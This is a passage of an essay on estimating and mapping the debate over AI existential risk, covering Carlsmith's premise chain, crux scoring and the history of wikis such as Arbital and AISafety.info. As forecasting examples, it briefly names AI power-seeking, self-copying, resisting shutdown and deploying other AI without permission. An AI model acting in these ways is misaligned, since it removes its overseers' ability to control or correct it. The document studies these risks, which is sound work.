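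According to the page, a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver more likely went wrong in the later stages, where he needed to imagine that Trump had already succeeded four times and ask what else would then be true. Even people who know to do this find it hard, because they revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one. Overall, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives a 1.6% chance that all are true. But if the first premise is true, the world is more likely to be dangerous, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second is also true, the chance of the third rises to 89%, and the remaining three rise to about 90% in the same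 way. Multiplying the first premise's 50% by these chances gives 27%, so treating the premises separately understates the chance that all six are true by a factor of 17.

The wiki page describes two other ways an estimate can come out too low. People tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the final probability towards zero. People also treat stages as necessary when the outcome can happen without them. For example, Silver's sixth stage was a convention fight, which never took place because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

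Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that a person who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so a six-step argument tends towards 1 in 64 and a three-step argument towards 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith's report also includes a three-premise version with figures of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This match is weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions agree.

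Soares's own figures for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which imply a 77% chance of catastrophe. For the six premises he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which imply 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy a little himself. But the number of steps can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith, because Carlsmith gets 5% from the same six premises. They disagree about how likely the premises are, especially 3 and 5. Soares could still argue that filling in a long list made Carlsmith's individual figures too moderate, and the arithmetic doesn't rule that out.

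Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. For example, someone might predict that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anybody assessing that prediction should multiply the probabilities of its parts. He thought the skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides. If one factor affects several stages, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, it should become a premise itself. He also denied that three premises were too many. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult and people have to fail at it, and a person can have separate doubts about each.

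Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on a long chain of conditions, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. It is just as easy to build the opposite chain, in which humanity might survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. With Soares's illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival comes to 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. That's a fair reply, but Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's chain, so an editor who publishes one chain should probably publish its opposite beside it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* made a simpler version of the point, that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed very high to the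 commenter.

The superforecasters' answers give a small test of whether chains lower people's estimates. The product of their six medians is about 0.2%, but their overall estimate for all six premises being true was 1%. The fallacy would produce this gap, but so could combining medians, since the forecaster with the median estimate on one premise may not have it on the next. A cleaner test would compare the product of each person's six estimates with their direct estimate. The survey included a question about whether the two differed.

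Splitting an argument can inflate a probability too, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Suppose a reader gives each of AI Impacts' ten arguments a 10% chance of describing how a catastrophe will happen. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one is right would be 65%. AI Impacts says such arguments often aren't independent, so the chance could be much closer to 10%.

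### Maps of hypotheses

Carlsmith's advice to turn a shared cause into a premise is hard to follow in a chain of premises. For example, how fast AI improves affects both premises 4 and 5, because rapid improvement leaves less time to notice and correct failures. A map can give speed its own box, with an arrow to each premise it affects.

Suppose there is a 40% chance of rapid improvement, and that it doesn't affect the first three premises. If improvement is rapid, premise 4 has an 80% chance and premise 5 a 70% chance. If it is gradual, the chances are 55% and 11%. I chose these figures so that the two premises still average Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, and the total is still 5%. But unlike the six original figures, the map now shows that somebody who became sure of rapid improvement should raise the total to 11%, and somebody who became sure of gradual improvement should lower it to about 1%.

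The alignment researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a map of this general kind in 2019, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. Most of its boxes contain disputed hypotheses phrased as questions, such as whether the first human-level AI will be best understood as a single agent pursuing goals, whether progress will jump suddenly, and whether today's machine learning can reach human-level AI. Arrows lead from the possible answers to other hypotheses, to ways things could go wrong, and to research that might help. For instance, a researcher who thinks AI will come as a collection of specialised services can follow the "no" arrow from the question about agents and see which worries become less pressing.

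Cottier and Shah left out claims that most people in the field accepted, such as that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This kept the map focused on disagreements within the field, but made it less useful to an outsider like LeCun, whose objections were more basic. They also warned that the arrows stand for evidence and loose connections, and that a reader might reject the reasoning behind an arrow. The map has no probabilities, so it shows which questions a hypothesis bears on but not how strongly.

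The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to add the numbers missing from the earlier diagram. Its 2022 summary report, by Cottier and six colleagues, extends that diagram into a set of connected models. The first part covers analogies and general expectations about AI. Other parts cover the routes to human-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities would grow afterwards, whether trained systems would develop goals of their own, what safety research could achieve and how people might lose control. The team built a first version in Analytica, a program for diagrams whose boxes contain calculations. Experts were to supply probabilities for the uncertain boxes, and the program would calculate the resulting chance of catastrophe. A user could then change one probability and see how much the result moved.

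The team finished the structure, the written explanation and an initial version of the software. The report doesn't present a full set of expert estimates run through the model, so it can't show which disagreements matter most. Part of the difficulty is the number of probabilities an expert has to estimate. If a yes-or-no hypothesis depends on four others, the expert needs sixteen, one for each combination of answers, and if it depends on six, sixty-four. Carlsmith's chain needs only six, so one person could fill it in and a dozen reviewers could respond.

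### Scoring cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. Carlsmith's premises are cruxes, but it will be decades before anyone knows whether most of them are true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, looked for cruxes that could be settled sooner. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's eight-week project in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Every two weeks, pairs from opposite camps met on a call, summarised each other's views and tried to think of events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds.

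The participants then gave forecasts on the top 33 suggestions. For each one they estimated the probability of the event, *c*, and the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it happened, *p*<sub>1</sub>. The institute already had each person's current estimate, *p*, so it could calculate *p*<sub>0</sub>, the probability of catastrophe if the event did *not* happen. The two possibilities have to average out to the current estimate:

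*p* = *c* × *p*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *c*) × *p*<sub>0</sub>

Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux by its value of information, which they define as how much knowing the answer would change a person's belief, in expectation. A standard way of calculating this uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

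The value of information is the person's uncertainty now, minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer:

value = *H*(*p*) − [*c* × *H*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *c*) × *H*(*p*<sub>0</sub>)]

A forecaster might put P(doom) at 3% and the chance of a major cyberattack at 15%. If her P(doom) would still be 3% after an attack, it must also be 3% without one. Her uncertainty about doom is the same either way, so learning whether an attack happens has zero value for that forecast. The attack might be terrible and well worth preventing, but arguing over how likely the attack is won't help her and her opponents settle anything about extinction.

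Now suppose an attack would raise her P(doom) to 10%. Her P(doom) without an attack must then be (0.03 − 0.15 × 0.10) ÷ 0.85, or about 1.8%. Her uncertainty is now 0.194. It would be 0.469 after an attack and 0.128 without one, for a weighted average of 0.179. The value is the difference, 0.015, which is about 8% of what she would gain by learning whether the catastrophe will happen. If she thought the attack only 1% likely, it could still raise her P(doom) to 10%, but the value would fall to 0.4% of that maximum. An event can therefore be alarming without being a good crux. Rosenberg and colleagues list such events separately, as red flags if they would raise a person's estimate and green flags if they would lower it.

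The question needs much more exact wording than "a major cyberattack". The version in the institute's study requires that at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030 rely on AI, and that a breach kills or injures at least a hundred people. A forecaster who cares about only one of these conditions may give the combined question a low score.

The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples, each with a 20% chance of happening. A worried participant starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% if the event happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. The worried participant expects to move by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the sceptic by just under one point. But under the entropy formula, the worried participant's crux scores 5% of the maximum and the sceptic's scores 9%, consistent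 with the report's description of them as 5 to 10% as informative as an oracle. An editor who ranked cruxes by percentage points would fill the map with those that move people who are already worried.

The answer to a question may change both people's beliefs and still leave them as far apart as before. The institute therefore uses another score, the value of discrimination, to measure how much an answer would change the difference between two people's beliefs. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and they agree on the chance of some event. Each person's possible future estimates, weighted by that chance, must average out to their current one, so the gap between them can't be expected to shrink. It can be expected to shrink only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

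Suppose the worried forecaster thinks some dangerous ability is 60% likely to appear by 2030, and would change her forecast to 35% if it did and 10% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks the ability is 10% likely to appear, and would change his forecast to 5.5% if it did and 0.5% if it didn't. Their current forecasts are therefore 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points. The gap would grow to 29.5 points if the ability appeared and shrink to 9.5 if it didn't. An onlooker who thought the ability was 35% likely to appear, halfway between their estimates, would expect a gap of 16.5 points, about 31% smaller than the current one. The real cruxes in the study were expected to close much less of the gap. The best one, on whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, was expected to close about 5% of it.

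Each score measures one crux in isolation. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, though an AI is more likely to write and deploy other AI without permission in a world where evaluators also find power-seeking. Adding up the values of several cruxes could therefore count the same information more than once, as can multiplying unconditional probabilities in a chain. A hypothesis map with estimates would handle this better, but experts would have to answer many more questions.

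### False precision

Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they communicated his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made it easier for people to disagree with him usefully. The comparison with the superforecasters supports this, because two people could both call premise 5 "uncertain" while one meant 40% and the other 5%.

But these figures are less exact than they look. When Carlsmith put low and high estimates into the same formula, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Settling premise 6 in his favour would raise the estimate from 5.1% to 5.4%, a change too small to be meaningful given that uncertainty. The institute recommended spending only about ten minutes on most of its crux forecasts, so a score calculated from them to three decimal places is more precise than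 the forecasts justify. An editor could show ranges instead, and rank only the disagreements that stay near the top throughout the range.

Some differences in the figures come from what people take the words to mean. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the systems in premise 1 would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The two definitions differ, so the estimates can be consistent, but Carlsmith wasn't sure that the definitions differ enough to explain the gap. People can also agree that an event has happened and disagree about what it was. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if an AI "resists being shut down", a worried forecaster may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that technically meets the definition.

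One superforecaster in Carlsmith's survey gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness", part of premise 1, could mean two things. Carlsmith averaged them for his spreadsheet so that they wouldn't distort the median. On a map, the editor could split the premise in two and keep both answers.

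## What has been built for AI alignment, and who writes it?

Several projects have tried to cover the whole debate about AI alignment, and most have had trouble finding writers. An editor can split a premise in two in a few minutes, but covering the whole debate takes far longer because somebody has to write hundreds of explanations and revisit them when critics object.

Arbital, the early wiki that answered the corporations objection, is the best documented project. Its founder, Alexei Andreev, tells its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). He warns that his memory isn't great and that some dates may be slightly off, but his two colleagues and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had the idea for the site, reviewed the account before he published it.

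### Arbital's design

Yudkowsky wanted Arbital to do what Wikipedia does and a good deal more. According to Andreev, the plan had five parts, which they would tackle roughly in this order:

1. Explanations: each page would explain one concept, and the site would choose a sequence of pages to suit what the reader already knew.
2. Debate: people could blog on the site and comment on any page, so that good discussion would gather in one place.
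3. Notifications: readers would hear about new articles and replies, and writers about comments and proposed edits.
4. Rating: the site would work out which pages and comments were good, even if people tried to game the scores. Andreev thought that a good enough system could replace Yelp, the site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses.
5. Karma: the site would rate the users too, and decide what each rating allowed them to do and whether a reputation in mathematics should count in art.

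Most of what has been built is useless without many users. Andreev built a question-and-answer system, for example, but hardly anybody used the site, so no questions came in and he couldn't tell whether the system worked.

The team spent the most effort on putting explanations in order. Each page could teach certain "requisites", require others, or both, and the requisites were themselves pages. Suppose a page on information theory requires logarithms, and the page on logarithms requires exponents. A reader who already knows exponents gets two pages, and one who doesn't gets three. The team spent a long time trying to make about 30 pages work together, and Andreev later thought they should have stopped much sooner, because only more pages and more writers could have settled their arguments about the design.

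A requisite indicates what to read first. Unlike an arrow on an argument map, it doesn't indicate that one claim is a reason for another, so a reader could follow a whole sequence without learning where its conclusion was open to challenge.

A page could also have several lenses, which were alternative versions for different readers, shown as tabs. One reader of *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), the announcement of the site's move, recalled separate versions for machine-learning programmers and for professors of decision theory. Writers could add short summaries that appeared when someone hovered over a link. They could also link to pages that nobody had written yet. These links appeared in red, so readers could see that an explanation was missing and potential writers could see what to work on.

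### What happened to Arbital

Yudkowsky pitched the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked at earlier attempts to organise knowledge, found "a huge graveyard of projects", and said no. In January 2015, tired of looking for a better company idea, he changed his mind. He reasoned that, at worst, he would build a tool useful to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the features and Andreev wrote the code.

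Building for one user can work if that user resembles the ones who will come later, but very few people write explanations as long and complex as Yudkowsky's. The two men also disagreed about when to involve other users. Andreev wanted to release something small and learn from its users, but Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give meaningful feedback until they had used the real thing, and he expected to bring in users himself once it was ready. They launched a private version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the end of 2015, but for many months Yudkowsky was the only person there who used it.

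AI safety was always the main subject the Arbital team wanted to explain. But they feared that a site full of AI safety articles, most of them by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance, so in 2016 they focused on intuitive explanations of mathematics. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined that spring. The team invited writers, held a writing party and ran a chat channel for contributors. To show what the site could do, Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and Nate Soares wrote one on logarithms. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but Andreev couldn't tell whether Arbital's format had helped or Yudkowsky had simply written a good guide.

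At its height the site had about a dozen regular users who wrote a few pages every week. It had between 50 and 200 readers a day, most of whom were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In August 2016 about nine investors put in $300,000, mostly because of Yudkowsky's involvement.

Around the same time, the team concluded that things weren't going well. They depended on Yudkowsky for decisions about features and often had to wait for him because he wasn't in the office every day. So the three of them took over the design, and after deliberating for about a month, they gave up on mathematics and turned to discussion.

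The new version was built around claims, which were pages that each stated a single proposition. Readers voted on a claim by giving it a probability or marking how far they agreed, and bloggers could use the same claim in different posts. If two people disagreed about whether AI would take over, their votes might show that they agreed about how capable the systems would be but disagreed about whether anyone could control the systems' goals. This was close to a way of finding cruxes, although the votes didn't record people's reasons for disagreeing.

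Andreev burned out in early 2017 and took a month off. When he came back, he wanted to build a better blogging site first and improve debate once people were using it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to keep to the original plan, and they left. He worked alone on the new site, a sort of Tumblr for mathematicians, until he burned out again later that year. He then began closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

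### Why so few people wrote for it

Andreev learned from the mathematics project that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but almost nobody would spend the time to write them. After the turn to discussion, he decided that almost everyone he knew also wanted better arguments online, but few would do any work for them, and he admitted he was no different. He thought summaries of debates were especially rare. The best recent example he could think of was one Jessica Taylor wrote after mediating a discussion between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano.

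Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his design had included incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time before building them. He added that he had never predicted many users for the versions they did build. Two commenters asked what the incentives were, but nobody in the thread described them. Another commenter pointed out that the team had found time to switch to something else.

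Andreev guessed that the team had built about 15% of what Yudkowsky had in mind, so Arbital's failure is weak evidence against the full design. But if the incentives for writers depended on rating and karma, they belonged to the last two parts of the plan, and the site needed writers for the first. Something else would have had to motivate people to write the first few hundred pages.

Qiaochu Yuan, one of the people the team asked for mathematics articles in 2016, explained in the comments why he never wrote any. He was already answering questions on Math.StackExchange, which he found almost too addictive. He didn't have to choose a topic there, because someone had already asked a question, and he could see what had confused them. When he answered, they thanked him or voted for the answer. An Arbital page seemed to him more like a Wikipedia article, with no particular reader in mind and little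 credit for the author.

He also disliked the modular format. If he wrote a few pages of a long sequence, his explanations would depend on other people's, which he hadn't checked and might have organised differently. If he wrote the whole sequence, he would have to remember all the earlier pages while guessing what an imaginary reader still didn't understand. He would have been more willing to explain logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie. A drawback of the requisites system, then, is that it made more work for writers in order to do what it was meant to do, which was save readers effort.

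Andreev took Yuan's comment as further proof that collaborative explanation doesn't easily work. Somebody then asked how, in that case, Wikipedia could exist. One of the first registered users of the Czech Wikipedia, whom the others call Jan, answered that in his experience a dedicated community writes most of it, not the random crowd of visitors people imagine. Its members get feedback, watch others improve their work, and gradually gain responsibilities and power. Jan had spent much of his early time translating rules and setting up ways to settle disputes, and he saw almost none of this in Arbital's story. Andreev replied that a colleague, Eric Bruylant, had done some of it part-time, but agreed with the criticism overall.

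Another reply was that contributing to Wikipedia is easier. A person who sees an error there can fix one sentence, whereas Arbital contributors had to write pages that taught the reader.

Arbital also did little to find readers. One commenter searched LessWrong for links to it and found none outside the site's wiki. Another thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times as many readers by sharing his best Arbital essays on Facebook once a month, and assumed he was deliberately waiting until the site was finished. Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or liked doing it. Andreev's conclusion may therefore be too broad. He observed only that few people would write for a site with at most 200 readers a day, most of whom had been looking for something else.

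Several commenters thought the team could have found this out in weeks, with little effort. It could have asked people to write explanations before building anything, or put one guide on an ordinary web page to see whether readers wanted another.

### The LessWrong wiki

By early 2025, Arbital's website loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could log in. That February, the team behind LessWrong worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's wiki. According to the announcement, Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words on Arbital, mostly about alignment. His articles on AI safety were a large part of what was worth saving, although Arbital's founders had worried about having a site made up mostly of them.

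LessWrong adopted lenses, summaries, red links and claims for its own pages. It kept requisites, the feature that took Arbital's team the longest, only in read-only form on pages imported from Arbital, so people writing new pages can't use them. The LessWrong team also made a low-tech substitute for requisites by picking about twenty pages and arranging them as a series, partly on the advice of paid test readers.

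Anyone with a LessWrong account may edit the wiki, though the team sets a higher bar for changes to the best imported pages. A writer who wants to make large changes can instead add a new lens, which is an alternative version of the page. The team offers lenses both to motivate writers and to improve quality. Someone who rewrites a whole Wikipedia page will probably see its previous author argue for reversing the changes, and many wiki pages feel as if a committee wrote them. A lens lets one person write a whole version and get readers for it.

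The wiki previously let users vote on each revision of a page to encourage good contributions, but this "didn't quite work out". Users can now like a page or a lens. The list of concepts ranks each page by the likes on its most popular lens, so one good rewrite can move the whole page up. This helps readers find good pages but does less to reward writers, because likes add nothing to their karma, the score that LessWrong users earn for posts and comments.

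Soon after the launch, a member of the team said that much of the ranking came from likes that he and a colleague had given. Readers asked for a prominent list of recent changes, where regular editors could notice and encourage one another. They also asked for a way to see every article a user had worked on, which the team agreed was an obvious feature to want but didn't exist yet. Both features are small, but they are close to what Jan said kept people writing for Wikipedia.

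The wiki at least belongs to a site that people already visit, and it shares that site's finances. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, asked for donations in late 2025, saying it needed about $2 million to get through the next year. That sum covers everything Lightcone does, including running a conference campus, so it gives little indication of what a wiki costs.

### AISafety.info

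AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, paid writers for a while to make up for the shortage of volunteers. Robert Miles started it as an interactive FAQ. Each page answers one question, so a newcomer can look up an objection without knowing its technical name. Researchers often disagree, and the site tries to represent all the major positions when they do, according to its page *What is this site about?*.

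The project got some of its questions from *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, a monthly thread on the Effective Altruism Forum where it invited the public to ask anything about AI safety without first checking whether someone had already answered it. It reused the questions and answers on the site. This gave writers part of what Yuan had missed on Arbital, because they were answering a real person's question and didn't need to think of a topic.

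The project advertised its first paid fellowship in early 2023, in *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*. Up to five writers would spend three months condensing material from across the field into short answers with links. A second fellowship, with at least five places, ran from July to October. AISafety.info offered $2,500 a month for full-time work, so five people for three months would cost $37,500. Volunteers contributed too, some at weekend write-a-thons. The instructions for one write-a-thon were to choose an unfinished question from a list, check that nobody else had claimed it, and draft the answer in its shared document.

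When AISafety.info soft-launched later that year, it had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. The fellows revised older answers as well as writing new ones, so not all 280 came from the fellowships. Still, AISafety.info spent most of its early grants on writers and left the programming to volunteers, whereas Arbital had raised $300,000 and relied on unpaid writers. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's 2023 funding request, reports about $46,000 from one funder and $54,000 from another, both for fellowships, and an offer of $75,000 from a third for another fellowship. An application for money to pay software developers had failed.

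The project's traffic figures are rough. In a 2023 forum thread, one reply from the project gave about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's several web addresses, while another said that traffic was pretty low. Both can be right, because the project was planning a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel and hoped for far more visitors. In a comment on the funding request, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, reported 15,000 visitors in 30 days, not counting the soft launch. That is about 500 new visitors a day, at least a few times Arbital's readership, though the two sites counted differently. Kaas had also been asked how long people stayed and how the site helped them, but he gave no figures for either, so we can't tell from the visitor count whether people found an answer to their question.

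The money has since run short. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal, opens with "Stampy is about to die" and says that the project usually spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. The staff were committed to finishing a chatbot and a video with Miles, but writing more articles would depend on donations. They asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months at the usual rate. The project's donation page showed $375 raised by February 2026 and $395 by May. These totals don't rule out help from a foundation, which would be unlikely to give through a public appeal.

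AISafety.info was still running on 20 March 2026. A copy of its front page saved that day by Longterm Wiki, another reference site, includes a request for visitors to fill in a survey about AISafety.info's strategy. A later introductory series by AISafety.info mentions more than 300 other articles. The funding request had already given the number as about 300, so the library seems to have grown slowly since 2023, although the staff may have rewritten many of the articles.

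### The AI Impacts wiki and an interview collection

AI Impacts and the researcher Vael Gates both produced collections of arguments without having to recruit a community of writers.

The AI Impacts wiki is organized by individual argument. It names supporters for most of the arguments, which partly answers Barnett's question about which case for AI risk is the most representative. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* names thirteen people, some more than once. It lists Christiano, Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the researcher Ajeya Cotra under the argument from competent non-aligned agents. It lists only the economist Robin Hanson, for a text from 2001, under the argument that competition between AI systems could produce outcomes nobody wants, and nobody under the argument from powerful black boxes.

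A critic can use the list to avoid attacking a position that no prominent person holds. It is a rough guide, since a missing name may only mean that AI Impacts hadn't found a suitable quotation. The list names only supporters, so readers can't tell whether a counterargument comes from a leading critic or from AI Impacts itself.

AI Impacts published the list on its blog as a snapshot of the wiki page, with polls, and asked readers how they felt about each argument. One commenter found at least half of the arguments very poorly defined and wanted them categorized by what people could do about each risk. That would produce a different list, because two arguments can rest on different premises and still call for the same precaution.

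In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-two were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to one of two major machine-learning conferences, and five were found through recommendations. The project published anonymised transcripts from the 83 who agreed to share them, sorted quotations by theme, and built an interactive walkthrough from the results. The walkthrough presents the interview questions, background on the risks, common responses from the researchers and possible counterarguments to those responses.

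Random selection has an advantage over an editor's list because the objections come from working researchers who hadn't necessarily looked for a debate about AI risk. In the interviews, the most common objections to instrumental incentives (much the same idea as instrumental convergence) were that developers wouldn't give a system an objective that caused the problem and that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. LeCun had raised essentially the same objections on Facebook three years earlier. An editor could start by answering the objections that come up most often in interviews like these.

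### How the projects compare

The rules for editing and for handling objections differ a good deal, as does the way each project has rewarded its writers.

| Resource | Unit of content | Who may edit | Where objections go | Pay or reward for writers | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | A page on one concept; later, also a claim to vote on | Registered users | Comments and votes on claims | Unpaid; likes and a small community | Closed; pages moved to LessWrong in 2025 |
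| LessWrong wiki | A page on one concept, with lenses | LessWrong users, under stricter rules for the best imported pages | Comments, reactions to passages, or a new lens | Unpaid; likes that add no karma | Part of LessWrong, which depends on donations |
| AISafety.info | An answer to one question | Paid editors and volunteers | Comments on the document behind each answer | $2,500 a month for fellows in 2023; volunteers unpaid | Online in March 2026, with a skeleton crew |
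| AI Impacts wiki | An argument with its premises | AI Impacts | Counterarguments on the page, comments on the blog copy | Part of the group's research | Page on competent agents last edited in September 2024 |
| Gates's walkthrough | An interview question with common responses | The project | Objections come from the interviews | Part of a research project | Based on interviews from 2022 |

AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes the arrangement in the third row, in which an edit button on each answer opens the document behind it, where anyone can leave a comment or suggestion for the editors.

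### Finding writers

A handful of people did most of the work on each of these projects. That fits Olah and Carter's account of research debt, but five cases can't establish the cause. The projects covered different subjects in different years, and some had the support of a large site while others had to build an audience from scratch. Nobody has run two versions of the same wiki, one with paid writers and one without, to see which gets more good pages. The projects in Andreev's "graveyard" might also suggest a different cause, but their founders didn't write down what happened.

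There may be no shortage of people willing to write about alignment. LessWrong is full of long posts that people wrote without pay. Andreev was pleasantly surprised by how active the relaunched forum was, and accepted this as some evidence against his view. He still thought that most people wouldn't do the extra work of building detailed models out of explicit claims, especially with others or without their names on the result. When a commenter suggested that bloggers mostly want prestige, he said he had come to the same conclusion in 2017.

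On this view, the hard part is getting people to do shared work that earns them no credit, and most of the work on a map is of this kind. Someone who checks whether an objection duplicates an older one, or moves it to the premise it really attacks, saves later readers a lot of time, but none of that work appears under their name. Lenses give a writer more credit for a whole page but do little to reward this kind of upkeep. AISafety.info's fellowships paid for editing until the money ran low.

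Interviews require much less work from contributors. A researcher who would never write a wiki page may spend an hour telling an interviewer why the case for AI risk seems wrong, and the conversation provides the immediate response that Yuan valued on Math.StackExchange. The interviewer then has to transcribe the interviews and sort the quotations, so the total work may not fall, but fewer people have to be persuaded to do it.

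A project could test fairly cheaply what motivates writers. It could take a hundred questions about alignment and randomly invite people either to answer one under their own name, for the person who asked it, or to write an unsigned wiki page on the same subject. A third group could receive a fee. Counting the finished pieces and having judges rate them would show whether credit and a real reader matter as much as Yuan's account suggests.

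Andreev's last idea was to recruit people who were already writing. Mathematicians had few good places to blog with properly typeset formulas, so he planned to offer them one, let them bring their readers, and return to explanations and debate later. He emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers and got a good number of enthusiastic replies. He stopped when the software was, by his estimate, 70% finished, so he never found out how many bloggers would have moved.

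## Can a critic get an objection recorded and answered?

A wiki needs critics as well as writers, but an objection can get lost at several points before it reaches the page. For example, one LessWrong commenter thought language models had weakened premise 2 of the argument from competent non-aligned agents, which says that humans won't know how to give AI systems good goals. These models learn about human motives from human writing, and companies then turn them into assistants.

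The commenter posted this under the LessWrong copy of AI Impacts' list. AI Impacts edits the list itself, so the objection will be added only if somebody there reads the comment and thinks it worth including. That editor then has to word it. If she shortens it to "AI systems may understand human values", a defender can answer that a system may understand what people want without caring about it. The short version leaves out the remark about assistants, which at least began to respond to that answer. The editor also has to put the objection under premise 2, where a reader who doubts that premise will look. If anyone has replied, the page has to show the reply or link to it.

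### One neutral text or rival versions

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit most of its pages, so critics can usually add an objection. But each subject has a single article, in which editors try to describe the main published views neutrally. They would probably remove the commenter's objection because it has no published source, much as Horn kept forum posts off his maps. These rules protect readers from cranks and one-sided articles, but they also take control of the wording away from the critic. Other editors can shorten, soften or move an objection until the people who hold it no longer recognise it.

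On LessWrong, a critic can instead write a rival lens, which is an alternative version of a wiki page. A member of the LessWrong team explained in the comments on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that the new lens can replace the original once enough readers like it. Both writers keep their own wording, but neither has to answer the other, and a reader who opens only the top lens may never learn that anyone disputes it.

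The ranking also gives more influence to users whose posts the community has already rewarded. A user's like counts for as much as their strong vote, and LessWrong gives strong votes more weight when they come from users with more karma. Readers can see who liked a page, so some people may hesitate to like an unpopular critique. Some people like a page because it explains a view well and others because they agree with the view, but the ranking counts both the same way. A critic's lens could therefore be clear and accurate and still rank low because most readers reject its conclusion.

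The higher bar for edits to the best imported pages applies especially to pages written in a single author's voice. If a critic inserted an objection into one of Yudkowsky's essays, Yudkowsky would appear to be making a point he might not accept, and readers could no longer rely on the page for his view. But these are also some of the pages critics most want to challenge. The team's recommended reading includes *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Arbital's answer to the corporations objection. A critic who thinks that answer is wrong may find it easier to write a separate lens than to get a sentence into the original.

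Critics can comment instead, but soon after the import one reader had trouble using comments to dispute part of a page. The page argued that goals a system pursues as a means to other goals are almost as tractable as those it pursues for their own sake. The comment button hid the article and opened a box for questions and proposed changes to the page. A team member agreed that the box put too much emphasis on proposing changes, but thought it made sense to make comments less prominent on wiki pages than on posts, because more of the comments there would be out of date.

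Hiding old comments spares readers complaints about sentences the author has since fixed, but it also hides good objections. The page's edit history lists comments along with edits, so a determined reader can work out whether the text changed after somebody objected. Readers would find this easier if an editor marked each comment as answered, accepted or still open.

### A place for every point

Kialo, a debate website, and the Deliberatorium, a program designed by Mark Klein of MIT, place each point in a tree below the question or claim it addresses. Moderators keep the tree in order. Deliberatorium users post questions, possible answers, and arguments for or against an answer or another argument. A critic can attack one argument and leave the rest alone. Klein (2025) points out in *The Medium is the Message* that gaps, such as a question without answers, are also easy to spot.

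An early version, the Collaboratorium, had its first field test at the University of Naples. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate*, 220 engineering graduate students spent three weeks discussing the future of biofuels in Italy. *Supporting Collaborative Deliberation Using a Large-Scale Argumentation System* (Iandoli and Klein, 2008) also reports 220 users. *Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Gürkan, Iandoli and colleagues, 2010) probably describes the same test, but reports 160 members, who wrote around 5,000 posts.

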